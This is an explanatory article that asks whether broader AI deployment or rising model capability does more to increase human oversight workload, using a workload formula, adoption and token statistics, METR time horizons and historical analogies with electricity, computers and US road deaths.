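# Can wider use of AI outpace smarter models in creating oversight work?

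## What is oversight burden, and how could wider use raise it?

Oversight burden is the human time and skill needed, in a given period, to check what AI systems do and to deal with the actions that go wrong. It includes the time a programmer spends reading code that an AI system wrote, and the time a clerk spends calling a customer to take back a refund that a chatbot promised by mistake. Oversight capacity is the human time and skill available for this work. When the burden outgrows the capacity, an organisation can slow its systems down, hire more people to check them, or let more actions go unchecked, which can happen without anyone deciding to.

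People and firms are using AI in more places and for more actions, and the models are becoming more capable. Both trends affect the oversight burden, and because they usually occur together, it is easy to mistake the effects of one for those of the other. A bank that does so can spend a lot of money on the wrong remedy. It might add reviewers or cap the number of AI systems it runs when it needed to test each new model harder before giving it access to customers' accounts, or the reverse.

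### What there is to count

An agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages, while a chatbot produces text for a person to read. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's central loop, in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes what happened and repeats. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, also defines agents by their tools and uses the tool call, a single use of a tool, as its basic unit of action.

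Other definitions of "agent" include light supervision. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says agents pursue goals "with little to no human oversight", and *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) refers to "only limited human oversight". These definitions are awkward for counting oversight work because a closely supervised system would not be counted, and the remaining agents would look unsupervised by definition. The tool-based definition avoids this problem.

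Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and permission to act. (Reid and colleagues treat the part that runs the loop separately and call it a harness.) Capability is what a model can do at its best on a task, whether or not anyone uses it for that task. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes a system's capabilities from its affordances, meaning the resources and opportunities it has to affect the world. Capabilities limit what the system can do, and affordances partly determine how close it comes to that limit. If two firms rent the same model, and one lets it read a calendar while the other lets it issue payments, the second firm has far more to check even though the model's capability is the same.

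A common measure of an agent's capability is its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take on tasks that the agent completes half the time. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, publishes the best-known estimates. As foxphilip's blog post *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains, researchers record how long human experts take on a range of tasks, estimate how a model's chance of success varies with that time, and find the task length at which the chance is 50%. A model with a five-hour horizon therefore need not run for five hours, and its users may never let it run that long. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at nearly five hours when Anthropic studied actual use of Claude Code, its coding agent. The median turn (the time from when the agent starts work to when it stops) lasted about 45 seconds, and only one turn in a thousand ran longer than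 about 42 minutes.

Volume can also be measured in tokens, the units of text a model reads or writes, which are often short words or pieces of words. Token totals are a rough guide to use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more computation per use. Token totals can therefore rise while the number of actions in the world stays the same.

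Deployment breadth is how widely people use AI. It has four parts: adopters, actions per adopter, the share of actions delegated without a check, and connections between systems. A hospital that starts using an agent to write up consultations adds an adopter. If its doctors also have the agent draft referral letters, actions per adopter go up. If the doctors stop reading the letters before they go out, the share delegated without a check rises. If the letters go straight to a booking agent at another hospital, that adds a connection.

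### An identity for the workload

For the checking half of the burden, four quantities are enough:

B = N × a × r × t

Oversight burden can be written as B = N × a × r × t, where B is the human time spent on review per day, N is the number of deployments, a is the number of consequential actions each deployment takes per day, r is the share of those actions that a person reviews, and t is the human time per review. The equation is true by definition. Which actions count as consequential is a matter of judgement. An agent that reads forty files and sends one email has made forty-one tool calls, but a firm might reasonably count one action. It can count differently as long as a and r refer to the same set of actions.

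Not all parts of breadth raise B. More adopters and more actions per adopter raise N × a, but the share delegated without a check is 1 − r, so review hours fall as that share grows. Connections have no separate variable, but they raise a and t. They raise a because, as Reid and colleagues point out, communication grows with the number of agents. They raise t when a reviewer has to piece together a decision that passed through several agents.

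A hypothetical company has 200 AI agents, each taking 50 consequential actions a day. People review 10% of those actions, and each review takes 3 minutes. That makes 10,000 actions, 1,000 reviews and 50 hours of review work a day, enough to fill eight-hour days for just over six people. A year later, the company has three times as many agents, each takes twice as many actions, and the company has halved the share it reviews because the new model makes fewer mistakes. Staff now review 3,000 of 60,000 daily actions, which takes 150 hours. The workload has tripled even though the company reviews a smaller share, and the number of unreviewed actions has risen from 9,000 to 57,000 a day.

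For steady change it is easier to work with growth rates. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, ln B = ln N + ln a + ln r + ln t, and differentiating with respect to time gives

g(B) = g(N) + g(a) + g(r) + g(t)

where each g is a continuous growth rate. If better models let people review a smaller share of actions, or finish each review sooner, then g(r) and g(t) are negative. Breadth outpaces those savings whenever

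g(N) + g(a) > −[g(r) + g(t)]

which is to say, whenever total actions grow faster than the review time per action (r × t) shrinks. Ordinary percentages mislead over large changes. For the company above, adding +200%, +100% and −50% gives +250%, and the workload actually rose by 200%. For a single jump it is safer to multiply the factors: 3 × 2 × ½ = 3. With actions up sixfold, the company needed r × t to fall to a sixth just to stand still. Halving r got it part of the way, and each review would also have had to take one minute instead of three.

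All this leaves out the other half of the definition, the work of dealing with actions that go wrong. That work needs a separate term:

total burden = (N × a × r × t) + (N × a × e × h)

Here e is the share of actions that go wrong, and h is the average human time spent fixing an error. Suppose the company's error rate falls from 2% to 1% over the year. Daily errors still rise from 200 to 600, because there are six times as many actions. The rate would have had to fall to a third of 1% to hold errors at 200. If one error in twenty takes two hours to fix and the rest take no time, h is six minutes. Incident work then rises from 20 hours a day to 60, and the total burden rises from 70 hours to 210.

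Since r appears only in the review term, a company can eliminate its review hours by not reviewing anything. But the errors remain, and h will probably rise because people will find them after the email has gone out instead of before.

### Workload and expected harm

Hours of oversight work do not measure damage. Arguments about the spread of AI often confuse the claim that wider use drives the amount of oversight work with the claim that it drives how much damage to expect. The first claim can be true even where the second is false.

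Expected harm is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by its severity, summed over outcomes. Probability and severity both come from safety engineering. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adopts an international standard's definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity, and draws on Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 account of risk as a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Multiplying and adding is more specific than "combining", and some people will not want to do it because it treats a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths as equal to one certain death. But it allows expected harm to be compared directly with workload.

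A hypothetical firm's agents send 10,000 meeting reminders a day. One in a hundred is wrong, and each wrong reminder costs a dollar. Staff check 10% of the reminders, spending 3 minutes on each. The firm also has one agent that probes its network for security holes once a day. Each run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an outage that costs $10 million, and checking a run takes an hour. The cases that follow change one thing at a time.

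| Situation | Review hours per day | Expected harm per day |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 51 | $10,100 |
| Ten times as many reminders, same models | 501 | $11,000 |
| Same number of actions, but a more capable security agent that can reach more systems, so an outage costs $30 million | 51 | $30,100 |

Wider use multiplies the workload by almost ten and raises expected harm by 9%. The more capable agent roughly triples expected harm without adding any work. A manager at this firm who assigned reviewers according to hours of work would put nearly all of them on the reminders.

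If every error at the company with 200 agents does about the same harm, three times the errors means three times the harm, and breadth drives both. The result changes if a few actions account for most of the harm. Anthropic estimated, from a sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible. At that rate, the company's 60,000 daily actions would include 480 that nobody could undo, up from 80 the year before, so breadth also adds to the more dangerous actions. But an irreversible action can be far from catastrophic, since even an email to a customer counts.

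Official documents define systemic risk differently, so two officials can agree that it is rising but have different causes in mind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "systemic risks" for risks that arise from how AI development and deployment change behaviour, organisations and society, rather than directly from capabilities. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".

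### Capability moves every term

A better model can raise both N and a, so comparing changes in those variables with changes in r and t doesn't show whether breadth or capability has grown more. N can rise because firms find uses for the model that its predecessor could not manage, though how far capability causes adoption is disputed. a can rise because an agent that can finish a day's work takes more steps than one that gets stuck after ten minutes.

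The share reviewed, r, depends on more than model capability. Between August and December 2025, among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, which suggests that a better model needs less supervision. But users also give the agent more autonomy as they gain experience. New users had the agent's actions approved automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions behind them. (Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns against 5%, so some of their checking had changed form instead of disappearing, and r as defined here misses it.) The longest turns nearly doubled in length over three months, and they grew smoothly, whereas capability alone would be expected to produce jumps at each model release. Anthropic infers a deployment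 overhang, a gap between the autonomy a model could handle and the autonomy users give it. While that gap lasts, r can keep falling without a new model.

One change sometimes affects two terms at once. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that replaces users' step-by-step approval, and reports that business customers who work this way ship about 25% more code changes.

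Review time, t, could rise or fall as models get smarter. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made it easier to check the work afterwards. Longer tasks leave more to read. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites work by Zhu and colleagues, who find that human oversight scales worst where tasks are easy to perform and hard to verify. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model the same asymmetry in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows, while the cost of verifying it depends on the reviewer's wage and experience and on how long errors take to show up, from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture investment. Firms then find it profitable to deploy agents whose work they cannot afford to check. Catalini and colleagues assume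 the shape of these cost curves and do not measure it, so their model shows only what could happen. A smarter model might shorten the review of today's tasks but also lead people to give it tasks that nobody can review in three minutes.

Timesheets don't get around the difficulty, because staff numbers change slowly. Suppose the invented company had kept its 50 hours of reviewers' time while its actions rose sixfold. The identity would then give the share of actions that staff could review: r = C ÷ (N × a × t), where C is capacity. Staff could review 1,000 of the 60,000 actions, about 1.7%, and the recorded workload would be flat. If B is to measure how much oversight is needed, r has to be the share of actions that ought to be reviewed, which is a judgement about risk and can't be read from timesheets. Reid and colleagues list a control that would at least expose the shortfall. An organisation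 sets a maximum sustainable load per reviewer and, when the load exceeds it, delays work, pauses low-priority agents or adds reviewers. A recorded review may also be cursory. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who approve prompt after prompt stop looking closely at what they approve.

Perhaps managers at the company whose review hours rose from 50 to 150 had planned the expansion for years and would have tripled the agents even on the old model. The new model then only allowed them to halve the checks, so wider use added work and capability removed some of it. Alternatively, the old model may have been unable to do the jobs that the 400 extra agents now do, and the managers bought them because of the upgrade. In that case, capability caused the growth as well as the savings. N, a, r and t have the same values in both cases, so telling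 them apart requires finding out how many agents the company would have run on the old model. This could be done by tracing how adoption and capability changed over time, or by keeping a few departments on the old model and comparing them with the rest.

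## How fast is AI spreading, compared with how fast it is improving?

Estimates of the share of firms using AI in 2026 were about a quarter, a third, more than half and nearly nine in ten, depending on the source. Estimates of growth agree more closely. Firm adoption has been growing by a factor of about 1.5 a year in both the United States and the United Kingdom. The number of tokens that customers put through Google's models grew more than fourfold in the year to September 2026. Time horizon, the best-known measure of AI capability, has recently been growing about tenfold a year. These factors can't be ranked against each other because they are in different units, and a tenfold longer time horizon need not matter more to a reviewer than four times as many tokens.

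### Counting the firms that use AI

The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the last two weeks. The programmer Simon Willison explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the survey goes to 200,000 businesses at a time, in rotation, so each business answers every twelve weeks. The share of firms that said they had used AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026.

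Older figures from the same survey don't belong in that comparison, because the question has changed. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services". A bakery whose owner used a chatbot to write a job advertisement could truthfully say no to that, but would say yes to the current question, which asks about "any of its business functions". The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that the share had risen from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, and that the new wording took it to about 18%. That added eight percentage points without any firm changing what it did, slightly more than the share has risen since. Another wording change may make the figures hard to compare again. On 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a reminder that the term used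 to be AI.

Other counts are much higher. Ramp, which runs a spending platform for businesses, tracks payments instead of surveying businesses. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of the US businesses in Ramp's sample paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. This measure includes subscriptions nobody uses and misses free chatbots, even if the whole staff uses them. It also misses AI features built into other software, as the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis notes in the FRED Blog post *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The post refers to "more than half of all businesses", which is too strong because Ramp's data cover only businesses that use its platform.

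The highest careful estimate comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, with help from central banks. It found that 69% of firms were using AI, while the Census Bureau's figure for the same months was below 20%. The Bureau's two-week window probably explains some of the gap, because a firm that uses AI once a month will often fall outside it. In the Census data, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 staff use AI, compared with between 21% and 24% in each size group below 50 staff, so a sample with more large firms will also show more adoption. The paper notes that published estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, and points to the choice of sample, the design of the questions and respondents' incentives as reasons.

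The highest estimate comes from a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which found that nearly nine in ten organisations regularly use AI. Benaich points out that 36% of the survey's 1,719 respondents worked at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, and that an organisation counted as a user even if it used AI in only one business function.

In the United Kingdom, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that the share of firms with ten or more employees using at least one AI technology rose from around 12% in September 2023 to around 35% in June 2026. In the first wave of a separate government telephone survey, which Technopolis carried out with IFF Research between February and May 2025, 16% of businesses used AI. The second wave, reported in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), covered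 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026. As well as adoption, it covered the percentage of staff using AI, how often they use it, and human input or oversight. These are much closer to the quantities that determine the oversight burden than whether a business uses AI at all.

Repeatedly putting the same question to the same kind of firm can show growth, even though none of these levels is the true one. Under the new US question, the figure rose from 17.3 to 24.6 in about ten and a half months, a factor of 1.42, or about 1.5 over a full year. The old US question gives a factor of roughly 1.6 a year. The ONS figures nearly tripled in 33 months, which is also about 1.5 a year. The growth rate is nearly the same across two countries and three different questions, so it is more trustworthy than any of the levels.

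That pace can't continue for long, because a US share growing by half each year would pass 100% in about three and a half years. On the broadest definition, executives already expect little further growth. Of those Yotzov and colleagues surveyed, 75% expected their firms to use AI in the next three years, up from 69% now, a factor of only 1.03 a year.

### Counting what goes through the models

Alphabet, Google's parent company, regularly publishes how many tokens customers send and receive directly through its application programming interface (API), which lets other software call a model. In the third quarter of 2025, Google reported 7 billion tokens a minute. In July 2026, Sundar Pichai told investors that the rate was about 22 billion, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). By October it was nearly 32 billion, according to a report on Alphabet's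 third-quarter results (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). The rate therefore grew about 4.5-fold in a year. It doubled from the first quarter of 2026 to the third, a pace of fourfold a year.

Over the same twelve months, monthly users of the Gemini app, Google's chatbot, rose 54%, from 650 million to just over a billion. The API figure covers software calling the models, not people using the app, so dividing one by the other would not give tokens per person. Still, the number of users grew by about half in a year while the volume grew several times over, which fits the surveys.

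Using four times as many tokens may not create four times as much work for anyone checking the results. Reasoning models use tokens on intermediate steps, and some agents read wastefully. An agent that rereads a long file at every step uses far more tokens than one that keeps short notes, even if both end by sending the same email. An action that needs careful checking can also take very few tokens, such as a large payment that an agent issues in a few dozen.

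Google's growth is also an imperfect measure of worldwide growth. Rijo cites estimates from the research firm Comscore that Gemini's share of US prompts across seven AI assistants rose from 17% in January 2026 to 30% in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%. Comscore measured assistants, not APIs, and didn't disclose its margins of error. But if business customers also shifted toward Google, part of its fourfold rise came from work previously done with competitors' models. However, Pichai described Google as "supply constrained", so customers may have wanted more tokens than it could sell.

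Total token use can grow because there are more customers or because each customer uses more. Pichai reported both, saying that Google Cloud was winning new customers at more than double the previous year's rate and that existing customers were exceeding their spending commitments by more than 50%. If the number of API customers had doubled over the year, for example, tokens per customer would have grown about 2.3-fold. If it had grown only as fast as US firm adoption, tokens per customer would have tripled.

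### Measuring what the models can do

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

A doubling time of 3.6 months gives about 3.3 doublings a year, or roughly tenfold annual growth. Small changes in the doubling time change that result a lot. In January, METR (2026) put the 2019 to 2025 trend at one doubling about every seven months, or only 3.3-fold growth a year, which is slower than the growth of Google's tokens. Going from one hour to 27 hours in the twenty months to November 2026 works out to about sevenfold growth a year, though the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

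The estimates are weakest for long tasks, and the recent trend depends on those tasks. METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set and relied on estimated times for the rest. The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was still 2.3 times the central estimate. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. An error like that changes the slope of the trend as well as its level. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks then in use, a problem the harder tasks are meant to fix.

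METR's tasks are also cleaner than most paid work. They are self-contained, a program can usually score them, and the people who set the times didn't know the project, much like a new hire or a freelancer. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Ramez Naam (2026) argues the same point in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, extrapolations of METR's trend give horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI measured on its own staff's work and 41 times longer than Google's figure.

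A constant gap of that size would not affect the growth rate, because measurements that are always 33 times too long still give the right growth factor. But Naam also argues that the gap is widening, which would affect the growth rate. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. His comparison covers only four months at one company, and it tests extrapolations, so it does not show that METR mismeasured its own tasks. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that AI's usefulness in ordinary work is also growing tenfold a year.

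### Putting the growth rates side by side

| What grew | Change | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI (Census Bureau) | 17.3% to 24.6%, November 2025 to October 2026 | about 1.5 (1.4 over the period itself) |
| UK firms with ten or more staff using AI (ONS) | 12% to 35%, September 2023 to June 2026 | about 1.5 |
| Tokens a minute through Google's model APIs (Rijo) | 7 billion to nearly 32 billion, third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 4 to 4.5 |
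| Time horizon at 50% success (Kinniment and colleagues) | doubling every 3.6 months | about 10 |

The right-hand column does not show that capability is growing faster than use in a sense that matters for oversight. Capability has no natural scale, so its growth factor depends on the scale chosen to measure it.

METR's own method makes this easy to see. It fits a logistic curve to each model's results, which can be written as

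p = 1 ÷ (1 + (d ÷ H)^k)

where p is the chance of success, d is how long the task takes a skilled human, H is the model's time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When d equals H, p is 50%, as the definition requires. Take k = 1 for simplicity and a task that takes a person five hours. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds half the time. Give the next model a fifty-hour horizon, and it succeeds 91% of the time. The horizon has grown tenfold and the success rate has grown 1.8-fold, while failures have fallen from 50% to 9%, a factor of 5.5. All three numbers describe the same improvement. Someone who wanted capability to look slower than token growth could report the success rate.

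The fall in failures is the most relevant of the three to oversight because it is closest to the error rate in the burden equation. But it would apply only to the five-hour task. If users give the better model fifty-hour tasks instead, its failure rate on that work is back at 50%.

Growth in the share of firms using AI has to slow down as the share rises, because a firm that already uses AI can't adopt it again, whereas a time horizon has no ceiling. The two trends also describe different models. METR tests the strongest public models it can, but many people use weaker ones, so a billion monthly users don't all benefit when the longest time horizon doubles. For example, Rijo reports that Google limited free Gemini accounts to its Flash-Lite model from 9 October 2026, withdrawing Flash and Pro.

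A fair comparison would convert both trends into hours of oversight. The invented company with 200 agents, which began with 50 hours of review a day, shows what that would look like. Its actions grew sixfold, and the new model let it halve the share it reviewed. Wider use on the old model would have taken review to 300 hours, and the new model at the old volume would have brought it down to 25. Those factors, 6 and ½, are in the same unit, and the first is plainly the larger effect. (The comparison takes for granted that the company would have expanded anyway.)

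Real organisations could do the same calculation if they recorded how many consequential actions their systems took, what share staff reviewed, how long each review lasted, how much time was lost to errors and which model did the work. They would have to keep those records through a change of model, with some teams staying on the old one. Adoption surveys provide part of the information needed to count consequential actions, and token counts give a rough indication of another part. METR's figures provide none of these measurements, because a model's time horizon affects oversight only through how people use the model.

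We can at least calculate how much review time a longer time horizon would have to save. Suppose consequential actions grow fourfold a year, in line with Google's tokens. To keep total review hours flat, average review time per action, counting unreviewed actions as zero, has to fall to a quarter of its starting level. If the time horizon doubles 3.3 times in the same year, each doubling has to cut that average by about 34%. If actions grew only 1.5-fold, as fast as the number of firms using AI, a cut of about 11% per doubling would be enough. A 34% cut is demanding, while 11% looks modest, so whether capability can keep pace depends heavily on which kind of growth in use should be counted.

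### Which part of breadth is growing?

Each additional firm that uses AI is another place that needs someone to oversee it, but the number of these firms is growing slowly compared with everything else in the table. Many new adopters also add little oversight work. Tabarrok's summary of the Census data shows that 64% of adopters changed nothing about the business to use AI. Among firms that use generative AI, 85% named writing or editing documents and email as one of its biggest uses, and only 13% named coding. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. In the United Kingdom, the average adopter uses just 1.6 AI tools, according to the ONS data cited in The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption*.

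These figures are compatible with a fourfold rise in tokens because some customers use far more than others. Nearly 500 Google Cloud customers each processed more than a trillion tokens in the year to July 2026, or over 1.9 million a minute, according to Pichai. More than 2,000 enterprises passed 100 billion. Average use per adopter can therefore be rising steeply while the typical adopter still uses AI for little more than editing emails. For oversight, the average matters more than the typical case, because total work is the average multiplied by the number of adopters.

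The share of actions that people delegate without a check is harder to measure. The closest measure in the Census data is whether AI has performed a task an employee used to do, and only about 10% of adopters said it had. Within that group, the share of firms that had handed over "a large number" of tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1%. Since about a fifth of firms were using AI, that 7.1% comes to roughly one US firm in 700. Even these firms may still have someone check every result. None of these adoption figures cover connections between systems, including the tools that let an agent act outside its own software.

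On the evidence so far, growth in oversight work is likely to be concentrated in firms that already use AI heavily. An official survey is poorly suited to detecting that growth because it counts each firm that used AI in the last two weeks once, however much the firm used. A company that runs 1.9 million tokens a minute counts the same as a bakery that drafts one job advertisement, and if the company's volume quadruples next year, the national adoption rate will not change.

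## What does the spread of earlier technologies suggest?

AI agents haven't been widely used for long enough to show whether growth in use eventually outruns improvements in safety, but electricity, computers and cars have much longer records. American factories took about forty years to get much benefit from electric power, which suggests that the people who oversee AI may have time to prepare. The history of cars is less reassuring, because although driving in the United States became far safer per mile during the twentieth century, people drove so much more that deaths kept rising from decade to decade until the 1970s.

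### Why electricity and computers took decades

Economists call electricity and the computer general-purpose technologies because most of the economy uses them and they prompt further inventions in the sectors that adopt them. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the theory in 1995. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) quotes their argument that such a technology opens up opportunities and seldom provides a finished solution. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg use the term "innovational complementarities" for the way improvements in the general technology make research and development more productive in the industries that use it. Cheap electric motors, for example, made it worth designing a new kind of factory.

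Designing and building those factories took a long time. According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, Thomas Edison's first generating stations date from 1881, and factories first used electric motors about two years later. By 1900, motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. According to David and Wright, electricity's share reached just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

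Before electricity, heavy shafts and belts carried power through the factory to the machines. Many early adopters of electricity kept the shafts and belts and used a motor to turn each section of shafting, which was called group drive. The large gains came with unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order of the work, and one department could shut down for changes while the rest kept running. But a company with a serviceable older plant had little reason to scrap it.

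For about three decades, manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the capital and labour used. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. David and Wright attribute only part of this to the electric motor. Regional utilities had made power cheaper, and the end of mass immigration from Europe had helped push industrial wages, relative to other prices, 50 to 70% above their level of a decade earlier. The forty-year lag therefore depended partly on events unrelated to electricity, so it would be a mistake to assume the same lag for AI.

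Computers were similarly slow to raise productivity. In 1987, roughly two decades into the era of information technology, the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Growth in US output per hour did not pick up until the second half of the 1990s, when it rose from about 1.5% a year to about 2.5%.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, trace part of such delays to how economists measure productivity. The usual method subtracts the growth of inputs from the growth of output:

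g(A) = g(Y) − s_K × g(K) − s_L × g(L)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, s_K and s_L are the shares of output paid to each, and A is productivity, which is whatever growth the inputs don't explain. Suppose a firm with 100 staff makes 100 units a day, then moves 10 people from production to redesigning its procedures around a new technology. Output falls to 90 with the same staff, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The new procedures are a valuable asset, but accountants don't count them as output or capital. When the procedures later raise output to 115, the statistics count the whole gain as productivity growth, including the part that is a return on the earlier investment. Measured productivity dips and then overshoots, which gives the curve its J shape.

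Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate that US productivity at the end of 2017 would be 15.9% above the official level if it counted the hidden assets tied to computer hardware and software. Some of the apparent lag in the effects of computers therefore came from how productivity was measured, so flat productivity figures are weak evidence that little is happening inside firms.

Working out how to check AI is the same kind of unrecorded investment. It includes training reviewers, deciding what an agent may do and writing procedures for reversing its mistakes. Firms would have to make this investment during the dip, before the returns arrive to pay for it. Growth may also be uneven, as it was with electrification, when factories changed slowly for decades and then nearly every industry sped up at once. If AI followed that path, demand for skilled reviewers would rise across the economy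 in the same few years, and firms would struggle to hire them from one another.

The analogy holds fairly well for reorganisation. As Census data showed earlier, most American firms that use AI have changed nothing about the business to do so, much like the factories that attached a motor to the old shafts. The analogy is much weaker for speed. Electricity's share of factory power grew by about 13% a year between 1900 and 1919, while the share of firms using AI has been growing by about 50% a year. These measures differ, because the first reflects how heavily factories used electricity, while the second reflects only whether firms use AI at all. Computers and electricity also differed from each other, so they provide little basis for predicting the course of AI. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, found that electricity spread more broadly, while the productivity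 slowdown was stronger in the computer era.

### Testing the question on the motor car

Cars allow a more direct test because the United States has official figures for both use and harm. Annual deaths equal miles driven multiplied by deaths per mile, just as AI errors equal the number of actions multiplied by the error rate. The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026) gives figures for every year. Each entry below is the level at the end of the decade divided by the level at the start.

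| Decade | Miles driven | Deaths per mile | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1910 | × 36 | × 1.24 | × 44 |
| 1910–1920 | × 13 | × 0.57 | × 7.6 |
| 1920–1930 | × 4.3 | × 0.59 | × 2.6 |
| 1930–1940 | × 1.46 | × 0.72 | × 1.05 |
| 1940–1950 | × 1.52 | × 0.66 | × 1.01 |
| 1950–1960 | × 1.57 | × 0.70 | × 1.10 |
| 1960–1970 | × 1.54 | × 0.96 | × 1.48 |
| 1970–1980 | × 1.38 | × 0.69 | × 0.95 |
| 1980–1990 | × 1.40 | × 0.62 | × 0.87 |
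| 1990–2000 | × 1.28 | × 0.74 | × 0.94 |

In the first decade of the twentieth century, driving became both more common and more dangerous per mile. From 1910 to 1970 it became safer per mile in every decade, but driving grew enough that total deaths still rose each decade, though only slightly in the 1930s and 1940s. Deaths peaked at 55,600 in 1972. Over the last three decades of the century, deaths per mile fell faster than driving grew, so total deaths declined. Even so, twice as many people died in 2000 as in 1925, because miles driven rose 22-fold while deaths per mile fell 91%.

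The early mileage figures are rough. According to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*, nobody estimated miles driven until 1923, so the figures for earlier years are presumably reconstructions. The Council's death rate for 1923 is 18.65 per 100 million miles, while the Federal Highway Administration's is 21.02. But whatever the exact mileage, driving plainly grew and deaths rose in those decades, so any improvement in safety was too small to offset the growth.

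Converting the table to annual rates makes the turn in the 1970s look less like a breakthrough in safety. Deaths per mile fell by about 3.5% a year in the 1950s and 3.6% a year in the 1970s, while growth in driving slowed from 4.6% a year to 3.2%. Safety had nearly stopped improving in the 1960s, so part of the turn was a return to the earlier trend, and the rest came from slower growth in driving.

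Deaths per mile never fell by more than about 5.5% a year over any decade. Even at that pace, total deaths would rise if driving grew by more than about 6% a year. Use of AI is growing many times faster than that, but an AI model's error rate on a given task can also fall much faster than the death rate on the roads ever did, so the 6% threshold doesn't apply to AI. Still, when use is multiplying, total harm can rise despite good progress on safety.

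### Which institutions changed the trend?

Massachusetts and Missouri passed the first driver licensing laws in 1903. The Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Licensing* dates universal licensing to 1954 and universal examinations to 1959. The national trend in deaths per mile shows no break at either date. Deaths had been falling for decades, but they rose from 4.92 to 5.50 per 100 million miles between 1961 and 1966. This is weak evidence against licensing because states acted in different years, so any effect would be hard to see in the national figure.

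In 1966, Congress passed two laws that authorised federal standards for vehicles and highways. The first vehicle standards took effect on 1 January 1968, and deaths per mile were falling again by 1970. The CDC's *Motor-Vehicle Safety*, a 1999 history from the US public health agency, credits the laws with rapid results, but a more detailed analysis attributes much less of the early decline to the standards.

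*Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), a study for the federal road safety agency, separates the effect of safer vehicles on road deaths from the effect of everything else. Kahane identified the safety equipment in the vehicles in each fatal crash and used earlier evaluations to estimate how many more people would have died without it. Among people in cars and light trucks, deaths per mile fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012. Vehicle technology, including greater use of seat belts, would alone have cut the risk to 44% of its 1960 level, and everything else would alone have cut it to 43%. The two contributions were therefore almost equal, and multiplying these percentages gives the remaining 19%.

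Safer vehicles and other changes reduced road deaths at different times. In 1975, vehicle technology was preventing only about 9% of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred, partly because many older cars were still on the road. Most of the improvement up to then had other causes. The large post-war generation was growing out of its most dangerous driving years, new Interstate highways were opening, and an energy crisis had led to a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour. But over the three decades after 1983, vehicle risk halved, while the risk from all other factors fell by only about a sixth.

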